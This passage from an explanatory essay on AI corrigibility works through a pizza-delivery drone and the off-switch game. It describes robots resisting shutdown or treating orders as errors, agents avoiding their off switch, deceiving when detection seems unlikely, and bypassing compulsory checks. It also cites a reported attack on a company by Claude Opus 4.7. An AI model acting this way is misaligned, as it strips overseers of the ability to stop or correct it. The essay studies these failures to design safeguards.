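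In a separate study, 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. The robot compared the effort of each push with the least effort that would have changed the features it knew about in the same way. If the push took much more effort than that, the robot learned little from it. People corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle, and the researchers ran two tasks for each feature, one in which the robot knew about it and one in which it didn't. When the robot didn't know about the feature, its behaviour ended up significantly closer to what people wanted than that of a robot with a fixed $\beta$. When it did, there was no significant difference.

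The method stops the robot from learning a wrong objective but doesn't help it learn the right one. A robot that ignores corrections it cannot explain may also ignore a person who is right. Bobu and colleagues suggest that later systems could switch to a richer set of objectives when confidence is low. But a richer set is more likely to contain a wrong objective that fits the evidence, so the robot needs more varied evidence to detect a problem. The robot also cannot use the method to tell whether the error is in the set of objectives or in the assumption about how people choose.

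It also requires evidence that fits the system's beliefs poorly. The assistant that always agrees with its users and the drone whose sensor matches its map both observe what they expect, so neither has evidence of its error before it does harm.

### Letting a person decide

A person may know what the agent cannot see. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Acting is worth $U$ to her and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for her but is unsure of $U$. If she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the robot gains

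$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

Their game is mainly about uncertainty over what the person wants, but the calculation also covers mistakes of fact. If the drone's operator can see the ground and never errs, waiting is worth $0.999\times10=9.99$ to the drone, compared with 9.79 for dropping at once. The gain from waiting is 0.2, which is also the value to the drone of a perfect camera.

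However, suppose the drone thinks she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever is below. Waiting is then worth

$$9.99(1-e)-0.2e,$$

which exceeds 9.79 only if $e$ is below about 2%. If the drone were 99.99% sure of a yard, the limit would fall to 0.2%. Ignoring a person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

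They also found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. Their results for people who make mistakes assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

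In the game, the robot tells the person what it plans to do, but real systems may not. In replays of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, a note from the operator was enough to stop the model. But the model rarely questioned whether it had permission unless prompted, so an operator would have had to spot the problem herself.

### When the robot stops listening

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models for later work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, and an incorrigible system is one that resists correction.

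In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. She knows the value of the risky action, but the robot does not. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever it learns from her, because both values are above 1. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the robot values shutting down at 0. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5, while the other cases add at most 1.9 to it.

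This robot has a wrong reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with a trivial change to the example. Suppose the reward function is correct, but the robot gives the −50 case too low a probability, and the person orders it to stop. If the robot thinks she gives the wrong order 1% of the time, her order multiplies its odds of the −50 case by 99. It still carries on if its initial probability for that case was below about one in 2,500. If that probability was zero, it carries on however often she repeats the order, because it treats each order as a mistake.

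*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a wrong prior about a person's rationality can also remove an agent's incentive to defer to that person. For example, a drone that wrongly believes its operator errs 5% of the time never asks her, so she cannot stop it, even though she never errs.

One reply is that some disobedience is beneficial. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot does no harm on average by departing from a person's advice, provided that its beliefs about her preferences are correct given the evidence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this disobedience is a benefit, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a flaw, as Carey holds. The theorem does not refute Carey's objection because it assumes correct beliefs, which are missing in his examples.

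Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard similar to Bobu's test. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, then checks whether its model predicts those orders. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot cannot tell two actions apart. The person always orders the better one, but the robot records both as the same action, so it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the check. After the trial it always performs the worse action, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the better one.

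Carey therefore prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In his example, hard-coded obedience to the off switch lets the person order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates a new problem, because a large reward makes even a sound robot shut down. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose by shutting down gives it no reason to prefer either option, so any small benefit from avoiding the switch will make it do so.

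Later work has clarified when a robot has reason to defer. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system shuts down appropriately under four conditions, one of which is that it knows what the person observes. The drone fails this condition because it doesn't know that its operator can see a highway. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even a well-intentioned agent to resist shutdown.

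Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes a robot that already tries to serve her, and offers a method for making an agent with any goal accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a small set of utilities that guarantees an agent will accept shutdown in a one-step version of the off-switch game where each player sees only part of the situation. However, an agent that wants its switch to work could still disable it by accident if it had a false belief about how the switch works.

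### Beliefs an agent cannot form

Xu and colleagues propose to prevent dangerous beliefs altogether, an approach they call *subjective model engineering*. In their model of deception, an agent deceives when it thinks the risk of getting caught is below the critical risk. Let $V_S$, $V_H$ and $V_F$ be the values of successful deception, honesty and getting caught. If $\Theta$ is the set of risks the agent can represent, they require that

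$$\Theta\cap[0,p_{\text{critical}}]=\varnothing,\qquad p_{\text{critical}}=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F}.$$

In words, every risk the agent can represent must exceed the critical one.

The same idea would stop the drone from dropping its pizza on the highway, but also from dropping one in a yard. Dropping breaks even when the probability of a road is about 4.8%, and this drone could never put that probability below 5%. A camera wouldn't help, because even after seeing a lawn the drone would still think there was at least a 5% chance of a road.

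An agent this pessimistic never learns when it is being too cautious. That may be acceptable for deception, since few people want an AI that lies whenever lying is safe. But the same caution could remove most of the benefit of deliveries, medical treatment and other useful actions that carry some risk.

The minimum risk must also be high enough for the payoffs. In the security experiment by Xu and colleagues, the critical risk was 0.45. If success had been worth ten times as much, it would have been 0.9. An agent with a minimum of 0.5 would resist the original temptation but give in to the larger one, so designers would have to know the highest payoff in advance.

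Another weakness, shown by the correction test, is that the agent is honest only because it expects to get caught. It would deceive if it learned that the risk was low. Its aim is still bad, and the belief that restrains it may be false.

Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to build such limits into language models, but their experiments set beliefs only through prompts:

- A separate module could estimate risk and never report a figure below the minimum. The module that plans actions might still form its own lower estimate.
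- Developers could add more examples of failure, ambiguity and caution to the training text. This might make optimistic beliefs less likely, but it would not make them impossible.
- Researchers could find the parts of a network that represent the risk and disable or restrict them. They would need to be sure that the network couldn't represent a low risk in some other way.

### Measures that do not rely on the agent's confidence

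The table compares the measures for a drone that is 99.9% sure that a location is a yard. In this example, one map label in a thousand is wrong, the operator errs 1% of the time, and the drone knows both rates. The comparison doesn't count the operator's time.

| Measure | Value over the highway | Average value per delivery | Does it depend on the drone's confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check when the drone thinks it worthwhile | −200 | 9.79 | Yes |
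| Compulsory check | −1 | 8.99 | No |
| Worst case, with a minimum of 95% and a camera | −1 | 8.99 | No, if the designer sets the minimum |
| Test whether any hypothesis fits | −200 | 9.79 | No, but it needs evidence that fits badly |
| Ask the operator when the drone thinks it worthwhile | −2 | 9.89 | Yes |
| Always ask the operator | −2 | 9.89 | No |
| Never believe a road is less than 5% likely | 0 | 0 | No |

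If the drone were 99.99% sure, it would no longer choose to ask the operator, and the value over the highway would fall from −2 to −200. The compulsory measures would work as before, but they depend on other people's beliefs. If the operator uses the same faulty map and cannot see the ground, she will approve the drop.

A confident agent also has a reason to get around compulsory measures. The drone believes the check wastes 0.8 per delivery, so it will drop pizzas without using the camera if it finds a way to, just as Carey's faulty robot avoids the place where its off switch works.
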